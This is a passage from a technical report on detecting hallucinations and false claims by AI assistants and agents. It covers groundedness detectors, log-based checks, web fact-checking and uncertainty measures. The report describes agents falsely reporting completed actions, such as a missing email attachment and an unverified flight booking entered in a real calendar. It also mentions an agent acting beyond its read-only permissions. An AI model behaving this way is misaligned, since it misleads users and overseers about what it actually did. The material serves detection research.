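| That probe averaged with LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

A trained detector can therefore match a rubric grader built on a much larger model, at least on answers that resemble its training data. An operator whose documents and answers differ from that data would have to label some of its own examples before relying on this result.

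These figures are probably too optimistic for a current assistant. RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models, whose error rates range from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A detector can raise its score by recognizing a weak model's style. On GPT-4's answers alone, LettuceDetect-large's AUROC was 0.767. On the two models with error rates near 10%, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 and the averaged score's to between 0.56 and 0.58. Rathmayr and colleagues advise operators with a different base rate to set their own threshold.

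Some of the apparent mistakes may come from wrong labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two LLM graders recheck the summaries in two older benchmarks. Where both graders disagreed with the original label, two people reviewed the case and sided with the graders in 15 of 21 cases in one benchmark and 55 of 63 in the other. Both reviewers had co-written the paper and had read the graders' explanations, which may have swayed them. Using additional automatic graders as the standard also has problems. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used them to measure the errors left after repair, and reports that they often disagreed with one another.

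### Checking reported actions against the log

When an agent writes "I sent the email", the best evidence of whether it did is usually the record of its tool calls. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses "overclaim" for a report that conflicts with the agent's own records. It notes that AI companies now look for these errors themselves. Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors the company found in coding traffic.

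To check an agent's claim about an action it says it took, software has to identify the action, find the matching call in the log, and compare the call's arguments, result and timing with what the agent told the user.

| The agent's claim | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| "I sent the email with the handbook attached" | A successful send to the right address, with the attachment in the call |
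| "All five files uploaded" | Five successful uploads |
| "The tests passed" | A test run after the last edit, with at least one test run and no failures |
| "Your order is submitted" | An order whose status is "submitted" rather than "draft" |

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that emailed a new employee to say the handbook was attached, although its tool call contained no attachment. An LLM grader that received the tool calls caught the error. In another run, an agent was supposed to take snapshots of a flight-booking page as it worked. It skipped them, announced that the booking was complete, and added two "confirmed" flights to a real calendar. A later check that looked only at the calendar would find the agent's own entries as evidence for the booking.

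*HINTBench* (2026) recommends judging an agent's action separately from its later report of that action. An agent that tries to edit a title with a read-only account has chosen an action beyond its permissions. If it then tells the user that the title has changed, it has also made a false report. If it instead says the edit failed, a hallucination check should pass its reply, because the only mistake was the action.

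Agents' claims of success are often wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared these claims with the state of the systems the agents worked on in two benchmarks, and found false-success rates from 13% to 89% depending on the model. The reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had a rate of 79% in one benchmark, and its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the task was complete instead of checks. In the same benchmark, false success was much rarer where an independent process could verify the agent's actions (3%, against 44–52% elsewhere). The paper cautions that establishing the cause would require more settings with independent verification.

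Ordinary code is better than an LLM grader at exact comparisons. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave an LLM grader the full conversation, every tool call and the source code of the rule-based checks. The grader still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations found by a system that combined those rules with LLM grading. When the researchers also gave it the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

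An LLM grader still needs a record of the actions. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) gives its grader a short list of completed calls so that it doesn't reward an agent for work the agent only described. This design is compatible with the one in *Claw-Eval*, because the grader there already had the tool calls and failed to apply precise rules to them. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) uses code for anything that can be checked against the logs, and an LLM for questions such as whether a report is complete and coherent. *ClawEnvKit* also records a neutral score of 0.5 if the call to the grader fails, which would be unwise in production because an outage would look like a series of mediocre answers.

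The log can also be misleading. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies tools that return an error or a timeout even though the action took effect. Suppose the courier company books Dana's collection but its reply never reaches the shop. If the assistant said the booking had failed, its statement would match the log but be false, and if it tried again, Dana might get two couriers. The paper's remedy is to look up the actual state before retrying, and a check can look it up too.

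In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) score each task by its final state. They rebuilt 281 tasks from real sessions with a coding agent and wrote programs that inspect the resulting files and output. They had to leave out tasks that needed subjective judgment. A shop can't rebuild every conversation this way, but it can check the courier's system to see whether a booking exists.

### Answers about files and images that never arrived

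A user may refer to a photo that failed to upload, and the assistant may describe it anyway. Much of the check for this error needs no language model, because the log should show how many images the request contained and whether each tool returned data, an error or nothing. If an image or tool result is missing, any specific description of it is unsupported. A grader only has to decide whether the assistant described the missing content or said it was missing.

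OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early tests of this behavior. In separate tests, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, gave models browsing tasks with broken tools, and gave them coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't overcome, such as missing network access. OpenAI then measured the share of responses that misrepresented what the model had done or known.

| Test | OpenAI o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
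|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar situations and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task, so the improvement may be smaller for kinds of failure the training didn't cover. The percentages also apply only when something has already gone wrong. In conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

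Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method is easy to reuse. Before each release, an operator can remove attachments or disable a tool in a set of test conversations and count how often the assistant carries on as if nothing were missing.

### An audit of industrial agents

In long tasks, one missing result can affect everything that follows. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) examined 225 runs by teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. In one run, a tool for finding anomalies in a chiller's sensor data returned nothing, but the next agent told the user that anomalies had been found. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the runs.

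The researchers then used the 213 runs with complete records to test how well five yes-or-no flags describing the quality of a run predicted the reviewers' verdicts. The best predictor was "clarity and justification". Hallucinations occurred in 94.3% of the runs that failed it and 9.1% of those that passed, which gives an AUROC of 0.908. The best classifier they trained on the runs themselves reached 0.689. Badave and colleagues conclude that such flags could support monitors that stop an agent while it is working.

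That depends on where the audit's flags come from. The runs used the test environment described in *AssetOpsBench* (2025). In one version of its instructions, an LLM grader gives six verdicts in a single reply. Five match the audit's flags, and the sixth is "hallucinations". An answer passes on clarity only if it supports its claims with evidence and doesn't contradict the expected behavior, which is close to a definition of groundedness. The grader also receives the expected answer.

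The names of the audit's flags suggest that they came from these instructions. If so, they are closely related judgments by a grader that already had the expected answer, not independent warning signs. In live use, there is no expected answer to give the grader. The flags also appear only at the end of a run, which is too late to stop the agent.

The reviewers' labels may not be fully independent of automatic grading either. Badave and colleagues call the human review blind, but each reviewer's file included an LLM grader's verdict on hallucination, which the reviewer was told to ignore at first.

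Overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result. The grader whose verdict was in the files flagged 141 of the 153 faulty runs but also 36 of the 71 sound ones, for an AUROC of about 0.71. The clarity flag matched the reviewers' labels much more closely, so it may capture something useful. A fairer test would compute the flag partway through each run, without the expected answer, and compare it with labels from reviewers who hadn't been given an automatic verdict.

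Even if the result holds, the flag would raise many false alarms in ordinary traffic. The published rates imply that it caught 149 of 154 faulty runs and wrongly flagged 9 of 59 sound ones. At those rates, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 25% of the flagged runs would be faulty.

### Where groundedness checks go wrong

**Wrong or outdated sources.** Groundedness checks miss errors that come from the source, such as Dana's outdated £4.99 return charge. Storing the date of each passage lets operators treat prices and deadlines from old pages with suspicion. Otherwise, only a comparison with another source, covered in the next section, will reveal the error.

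A strict check may flag a correct inference as unsupported because no passage states it. Suppose a customer bought a toaster on March 1, the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the assistant says on April 10 that it is too late to return it. Datadog lets its customers flag only contradictions, which would avoid this false alarm but would also miss an unsupported promise, such as a refund within three working days. A better approach may be to have the grader list the facts behind an inference and check that each one is in the sources, and to use ordinary code for dates and sums.

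Graders also make the opposite mistake, flagging honest reports of failure. Badave and colleagues found that theirs sometimes marked a failed tool call as a factual hallucination when the agent had only reported the error.

The evidence needed to check an answer may be in several places. One page may allow returns within 30 days, while another excludes opened items. A check that compares "You can return the opened kettle" with only the closest passage may find support and miss the exclusion, so it should also search for exceptions. In code, the evidence for a single line, such as the definition of a name it uses, can be in another file or in a library's documentation. Kovács and colleagues had to add such definitions to their test material because correct names otherwise looked invented.

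Summaries may be hard to check for a similar reason, since one sentence can combine facts from distant parts of a document. *SIRIN* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 for two trained classifiers on RAGTruth's question-answering task, but only 0.62 to 0.63 on its summaries.

**Long contexts.** An agent's log can easily exceed the amount of text a detector accepts. The two detectors that Kovács and colleagues trained take up to 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. The probe from Rathmayr and colleagues cuts its input at 4,096 tokens, starting from the end, where the answer is. No test item was long enough to trigger the cut, so their results don't show how the probe would handle a 50,000-token log.

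Splitting the material into pieces solves the size problem but can cause false alarms. Most pieces will have nothing to do with a given claim, so the check has to accept support from any one piece and still test the others for contradictions. If it wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of pieces, and these errors are independent, a sound claim compared with 20 pieces has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Searching for the few most relevant pieces first reduces that risk, but the check may then miss a passage that contains an exception to the claim.

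## Verifying claims against outside sources

A groundedness check can't show that Dana's £4.99 return charge is outdated or that American mains voltage isn't 230 volts, because detecting either error requires evidence from outside the material the assistant had. Software can check the return charge by reading one field in the shop's pricing system, but to check the voltage it has to search for evidence and weigh what it finds.

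### From a claim to a dated verdict

A search-based check of the voltage would go as follows.

1. Select the claims worth checking. The voltage is one, because Dana may buy a kettle that won't work properly in Chicago. "I'm sorry about the leak" isn't a factual claim, and the courier booking is a matter for the log.
2. Write a search query. "Mains voltage United States" is better than "US mains voltage 230 volts", which may bring up pages that contain the wrong figure.
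3. Choose the evidence. An electrical standards body is a better source than a travel forum.
4. Return a verdict of true, false or unsure.
5. Record the source, the relevant passage and the date on which the software read it.

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes the full instructions for a two-step version of this procedure. First, OpenAI's o3 model lists the claims in an answer, keeping only real-world facts relevant to the user's question and rewriting each one to make sense by itself, much as a groundedness check does. Software then groups the claims into batches of ten and sends each batch, with the original question and answer, to another instance of o3. This instance can browse the web, with up to three searches per claim. It marks each claim true, false or unsure, and returns links, excerpts and summaries as evidence.

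The second instance receives the original answer because the first may have rewritten a claim badly. If the evidence contradicts the rewritten claim but not the answer, the grader's instructions are not to count an error. The output format has no date field. An operator should add one because prices change, and a check on Friday could reject a claim that was true when the assistant wrote it on Monday.

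The operator also has to decide how to count claims marked "unsure". If a grader marks 85 of 100 claims true, 5 false and 10 unsure, the error rate is 5% of all claims, 5.6% of claims with a firm verdict, or 15% if unsure claims count as errors.

Search engines return short excerpts, which often can't settle a technical claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE, an older checker that relies on such excerpts, rejected a sound claim about particle physics because the excerpts didn't cover it. The paper's own checker opened the cited review article and found the support. It searches for up to five rounds per claim. Each round returns five candidate sources, of which the checker usually opens at most two web pages and one PDF, and a language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient to stop. The grader then receives the most relevant passages, up to about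 1,500 words.

Two postgraduate students labeled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which gave the researchers a standard for comparing three checkers.

| Agreement | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
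| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The three-point gap between the best two checkers in the last column amounts to about four claims, too few to rank the two checkers. The lead over SAFE is more convincing, but SAFE's missing context accounts for only half of the cases behind it. In the rest, the checkers applied different standards for how closely a claim's wording had to match the source.

### Looking up citations, packages and records

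An exact lookup checks whether a specific item exists and contains what the assistant attributes to it. This takes less judgment than a search, as long as the software looks in the right place.

| What the assistant mentions | Where to look | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | The address itself | The page opens and contains the attributed statement |
| A court case | A court's site or a legal database | Parties, volume, page, court and year, then the ruling |
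| A software package | The registry that distributes it | Name and version |
| A product | The shop's catalog | Model number, specifications and current price |
| An order or account | The customer database | Customer, date, amount and status |

Under Fan and colleagues' rules, a legal citation must match a real record in every detail the assistant gives, and it fails if several cases could fit. The grader may not silently correct a mistake. It compares the assistant's description with the text of the ruling only after it finds an exact match.

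Strict matching exposes citations that combine the name of one case with the page number of another, but it also rejects harmless slips. In one test on research questions, the checker rejected a reference to a real physics article because the assistant gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. A human reviewer accepted the reference, and a reader could easily have found the article. An operator could record such a slip as a minor error and keep the serious label for sources that don't exist.

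In a more worrying mistake, the checker rejected a correct citation to *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a real appeals court decision from 2003, because it found the decision online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. Inadequate search results were the most common cause of wrong verdicts on whether legal sources exist. Failing to find a match is strong evidence that a citation is invented only if the collection searched is complete. A legal database that covers every reported decision of a court can provide that evidence, while a general web search usually can't.

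Package registries are complete, so if a name isn't listed, the package doesn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 responses each and counted how often they named nonexistent packages. These names made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the best of the newer models does no better. A quick registry lookup would catch these names before the user runs the installation command.

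Finding a package doesn't show that it is safe or suitable. Someone could register a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent, and the lookup would then succeed. The operator can reduce this risk by also checking the package's publisher and age.

Function names are harder to look up. The Python library pandas has no function called `read_jsonl`, but a function missing from every public library may still be valid if it is defined earlier in the same answer. Fan and colleagues therefore give their grader the whole answer when checking code. To save time, the grader stops at the first error of each type (installation, import or function call). This is enough to count faulty answers, but a developer repairing one would need the full list.

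### OpenAI's August 2025 evaluation

The batch procedure above used questions from public benchmarks. In a separate evaluation in the same system card, OpenAI used prompts meant to represent real ChatGPT conversations, unlike the evaluations covered in a later section, which are built from errors that users have flagged. The models could browse the web, and an LLM grader with web access identified major and minor factual errors in their answers.

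To validate the grader, people independently assessed claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had. This is plausible because checking facts is tedious and reviewers miss things, but the card doesn't give the number of cases inspected or the share in which the grader was right.

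The 75% agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. The grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong, so 25% disagreement in a random sample would mean that people had rejected at least 12% of all claims after the grader had passed them. That would be unlikely if the grader finds more errors than people do, unless people often rejected sound claims. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had flagged. If so, the 75% reflects the precision of the grader's flags more than its recall. It does not measure errors in sentences that the grader never extracted.

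A chart that OpenAI published with the card gives these results.

| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first two columns can diverge because only the claim rate includes minor errors, and because longer answers have more chances to contain a major error. For example, o3 had a slightly lower claim rate than GPT-4o but a higher answer rate. Judging from the chart, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer and GPT-4o about 7.8, which may explain the reversal.

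Errors can also cluster. If o3's errors were all major and independent, about 70% of its answers would contain at least one. Measurement found a major error in 22.0% of answers, so most of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers. The answer rate is more useful to an operator worried about harm to users, while the claim rate is more useful for comparing assistants whose answers differ in length.

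Counting correct claims helps show whether a model lowered its error rate by saying less. gpt-5-main gave 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so its users got somewhat less information along with fewer errors. gpt-5-thinking gave only 6% fewer than o3, while its claim error rate was 65% lower. Refusals can distort a comparison in the same way. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mention but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

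On the public benchmarks, where OpenAI used the batch procedure, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, both with and without browsing. On the ChatGPT-style prompts, its claim error rate was lower by a factor of only 2.8. The benchmarks ask for biographies and detailed accounts of well-defined topics, and the gain seems to have carried over only partly to ordinary requests. o3 graded the benchmarks and might have overlooked its own mistakes, but that would have favored o3.

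These figures date from August 2025, and later ones may not be comparable. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 gives GPT-5 Thinking a claim error rate of 1.1% and an answer error rate of 7.3%. The first figure is much lower than in August and the second is higher, although the model appears to be the same, so the prompts, the grader or the definitions had probably changed. To track its assistant's progress, a company should rerun the old model whenever it changes the evaluation.

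### Citations over several turns

Short factual questions have become too easy for models with web search. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of such questions, and that an estimated 3% of its questions are faulty. They built a harder benchmark, HalluHard, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, each based on the conversation so far.

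In every subject except programming, the model must cite a source for each factual claim. The checker samples up to five claims per answer. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support it. In programming, the whole answer fails if it contains an invented package, function or argument. The February 2026 paper reports these failure rates for the two models it tested both with and without web search.

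| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and reduced it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus in programming, but these increases may be due to chance. Both models now have successors, so the absolute rates are probably out of date.

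Most of the gain from search came from citing real sources. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's lacked support in the cited source. A check that only confirmed that each paper existed would have caught about one in eight of GPT-5.2's failures and one in four of Opus's.

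In one such failure, the assistant correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that models make these mistakes because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details may appear only in its full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, so Claude's lower rate may be partly because it chose sources that are easier to read.

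In law, research and medicine, models made more errors in later turns. One possible reason is that earlier mistakes stay in the text the model reads, and it builds on them. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without thinking gave 166 faulty references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Repeated references are probably too rare to explain the whole increase, and the follow-up questions may have been harder. In programming the error rate fell, which the researchers attribute to conversations narrowing from a broad request to fixing one function.

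Operators can have the software keep a list of the references it has rejected in a conversation. It can then easily flag any that come up again, with no need for another search.

HalluHard's 30% isn't comparable to the 4.5% that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking. HalluHard uses deliberately difficult questions, and its checker tests whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true claim with the wrong source fails. OpenAI's grader checked whether the claim was correct.

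The checker also rejects claims that their sources only partly support. An answer on teaching physics cited Carol Dweck's book on learning for the idea that struggle can help students, and added sample questions for a teacher to ask. The checker rejected the whole claim because the sample questions aren't in the book, but the human reviewers accepted it. In law, a person reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with 86% of those on whether the source supported the claim. Reviewing existing verdicts tends to produce more agreement than judging the claims afresh.

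### Where a search can mislead

A web search for Dana's return charge could lead the grader to record two sources in favor of a false claim, because the top result would probably be the shop's own outdated page, and a price comparison site might have copied the figure from it. When several pages agree, the check should trace where each one got the information and count copies as a single source. An assistant that can browse may also have taken its error from the same page that the grader later finds. For claims about safety or money, an operator could require a source from a short approved list.

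New events cause the opposite problem. If the shop starts selling a kettle that came out last week and the search finds nothing about it, a grader relying on training data that ended months earlier may conclude that the assistant invented the product. The grader's instructions should include today's date and require the answer "unsure" when a general search finds nothing. Looking up the kettle in the shop's catalog would settle the matter. HalluHard tests this problem poorly because it draws on research papers published up to 2023 and medical guidelines available before then, while its grader, GPT-5-mini, has training data up to May 2024.

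Some questions have no agreed answer. Manufacturers may disagree about whether vinegar is safe for descaling a kettle, and a grader that must choose between true and false will count one side's view as an error. OpenAI's instructions allow "unsure" when a claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive. It often helps to check who holds a view instead of whether the view is right. A grader can give a definite verdict on "The manufacturer advises against vinegar," for example, and HalluHard limits its medical questions to published guidelines so that a grader can verify the citations. The assistant may still mislead the user by presenting one side of a dispute as settled, which a check of each claim in isolation can miss.

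The web also has no reliable record of most people's lives. Monperrus (2026) built a test from his own biography and checked what 29 models wrote about him against his own knowledge. Several models made no errors. The best LLM graders recognized the known errors with an F1 of 0.93. This doesn't show that a grader could find such errors about an ordinary customer by searching the web. A search for Dana might find someone else with the same name, and including her address in the query would disclose it to the search company. The operator should check facts about customers against its own records or ask the customer.

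### Missed claims and the cost of checking

A search-based check can't find an error in a claim it never extracted. OpenAI's instructions leave out claims that aren't relevant to the question, so a false aside may go unchecked. Advice can also imply a claim without stating it. If the assistant tells Dana that "all you need is a plug adapter", it implies that the kettle will work on American voltage. The claim-listing instructions could ask for the facts each piece of advice depends on, though the model may then add assumptions the assistant didn't make.

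Fan and colleagues tested their extractor on ten answers about research. It found every claim that the two people checking the answers had found, plus seven valid ones that one or both of them had missed. This is encouraging, but the extractor looks only for claims attached to a source. An assistant in production may cite sources for only some of its claims, and the extractor would miss the rest.

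Sampling leaves more claims unchecked. The ten answers contained about twelve claims each. If one of twelve claims is wrong, a random sample of five will include it only 42% of the time. Sampling works for estimating an error rate, but an operator that wants to stop a particular bad answer has to check every claim that could do harm.

A claim can also appear to pass because the grader couldn't read the source. When a site is down or blocks access, HalluHard instructs the grader to put "No" under "hallucination" and explain the technical problem in other fields. An operator that copied this format and counted only the final verdict would treat an unchecked claim as sound. Adding a separate "not checked" result and tracking how often it occurs would be safer.

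The searches for Fan and colleagues' ten answers cost about $0.11. At that rate, searches for 100,000 answers a week would cost about $1,100, plus the cost of the grading model. The total was about a third of what it cost to have an OpenAI model do its own web searches. Human checking is far more expensive, since the two students needed about ten hours for the same answers. Long answers cost much more to check, because OpenAI's instructions allow for up to 100 claims per answer, which could require 300 searches.

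The many rounds of searching and reading also make this method too slow for most inline checks. An operator can use exact lookups inline and run this method after delivery, either on a sample of answers or on those a cheaper check has flagged. Storing verdicts saves money too, because the shop doesn't have to check American mains voltage every time it comes up. Each stored verdict should expire after a period that suits the fact. A voltage standard can stay for years, but a delivery charge may need checking every day.

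## Checking for error when there is no source to compare with

Suppose Dana also asks what year her kettle first went on sale. The shop's pages don't give the year, no log records it, and a web search may find nothing reliable. The operator can still have the model answer again to see whether the answer changes, or measure the model's uncertainty as it generated the first answer.

### Semantic entropy

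Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. The check has three steps.

1. Send the model the same input several times, for example ten, and collect the answers.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "2019" and "It came out in 2019" form one group.
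3. Take the share *p* of answers in each group and compute the entropy, adding over the groups:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

If seven answers give 2019, two give 2017 and one gives 2021, then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give the maximum, about 2.30.

Suppose the model has wrongly learned that American mains voltage is 230 volts and gives that figure all ten times. The answers form one group, so *p* is 1 and H is zero, as they would be for ten correct answers. Asking repeatedly where the courier will collect also gives an H of zero, because each answer draws on the same outdated note about Leeds.

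The score describes the question, not the answer Dana received. If nine answers give 2019 and one gives 2017, H is only 0.33 even if Dana received the 2017 answer, which is probably wrong. An operator should also record whether the delivered answer falls in the largest group. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the model always answers the same way. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row 35% of the time.

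The grouping step can cause false alarms. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about the launch of a television service, where some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The software put the two dates in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Open-ended requests are a bigger problem. If Dana asks for ideas for a housewarming present, ten good replies may have ten different meanings.

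Generating ten extra answers costs about ten times as much as generating the original. Grouping them takes up to 90 entailment judgments if they all differ, since there are 45 pairs to compare in both directions. The model can write the answers in parallel, which limits the delay. With an agent, the software has to reuse the logged tool results, because calling the tools again could repeat actions such as booking Dana's courier.

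### Other signs of uncertainty

| Check | Access needed | Extra cost | Can it run while the model writes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Text of the answers; token probabilities are optional | Several more answers and many comparisons | No |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Text of the answers | One or more extra answers | No |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Almost none | Yes |
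| Stated confidence | Text | A few extra words or one short call | No |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | Labeled training data, then almost none | Yes |

A check can measure **agreement between repeated answers** without sorting them into groups. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, tests whether other answers support or contradict each sentence of the original. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested is simpler.

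**Token probabilities** are available from some AI companies' interfaces. A common score is perplexity, which for an answer of *N* tokens with probabilities *pᵢ* is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

Perplexity averages uncertainty over the whole answer, so a single doubtful number can have little effect on it. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.95, perplexity is 1.05. If one of those tokens is a year with a probability of only 0.2, perplexity rises to just 1.14. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the average uncertainty over the answer with the maximum at any one token. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score was statistically indistinguishable from methods that generate several answers. For short factual answers, that is a strong argument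 for trying token probabilities first.

A token can also have low probability because several wordings would fit. A model may split probability between "roughly" and "about", for example, even when it is certain of the fact. If the AI company doesn't reveal token probabilities, an operator can estimate them by running the answer through a separate open model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which can differ from the first's because the two models have different knowledge and styles.

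To check **stated confidence**, the operator asks the model how sure it is of its answer. Any assistant can give a figure, but the figure is itself generated text. If the model gives 90% for right and wrong answers alike, the figure doesn't help the operator find errors. In a variant, the operator asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability it assigns to the word "true" or "false", which requires access to token probabilities.

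**Probes** are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The grounding probes described earlier judge an answer against supplied documents, whereas the ones here estimate whether it is wrong with no document at all. In the simplest kind, the estimated risk at a token is

risk = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at that token, *w* and *b* are weights learned from labeled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes *h* anyway, so the check adds almost no delay.

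A probe can even run before the assistant starts its answer, which is one of two settings that *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) defines. A warning then would let the assistant search for the year instead of guessing. The model's activations may already contain useful information at that stage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that activations indicate whether a question is answerable, even when the model goes on to invent an answer.

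A probe can't correct the errors it finds. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering, which adjusts the model's activations directly, failed to correct errors that probes could detect.

### The first experiments and a wider comparison

Azaria and Mitchell built an early probe, SAPLMA, which separated true from false statements more accurately than the model's output probabilities did. Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024. They ran six models on five sets of questions, withholding the reference passages so that the models would make enough mistakes to study. These are the average AUROC scores over the 30 combinations.

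| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.790 |
| Probability that the model gives to its answer being true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| Simple classifier on internal activations | 0.687 |

The classifier did worse on question sets that differed from its training data, while semantic entropy needs no training. Farquhar and colleagues also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and checked 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy computed from these answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

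They call the errors that their method targets "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent ones the method can't detect, so they argue that a good score means confabulations were a major source of error. That is reasonable for the models they tested, but those models are now old, and the proportion of errors that are confabulations may have changed.

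Later comparisons have been less favorable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 methods on the same answers for 17 datasets. Here are some of the AUROC scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Questions | Mathematics | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
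| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, five answers | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Perplexity, which needs only the original answer, beat semantic entropy on everything except code. The probe was best in all four columns, though it had the advantage of training on labeled answers from each dataset. Using activations does not guarantee a good result. CCS also uses them but scored 0.56 on questions, below stated confidence. Rankings also change from model to model. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.81 on questions for this model and 0.66 for a smaller Llama.

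Semantic entropy's score of 0.51 on mathematics is no better than guessing, but this may be due more to the implementation than the idea. In a different 2025 test, covered below, it scored 0.85 on harder problems with the same Llama model. Two full solutions rarely entail each other line by line, so grouping whole solutions may separate those that reach the same result. Grouping only the final results would probably work better. An operator shouldn't rely on either figure without testing its own version on its own traffic.

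### Long answers and unfamiliar subjects

Most of these tests use short answers with one fact each, but a deployed assistant may write several paragraphs. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented "entities", such as names, dates and citations, by scoring every token of a long answer as the model writes it. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label the entities in some 25,000 training answers. An entity's risk score was the highest score among its tokens.

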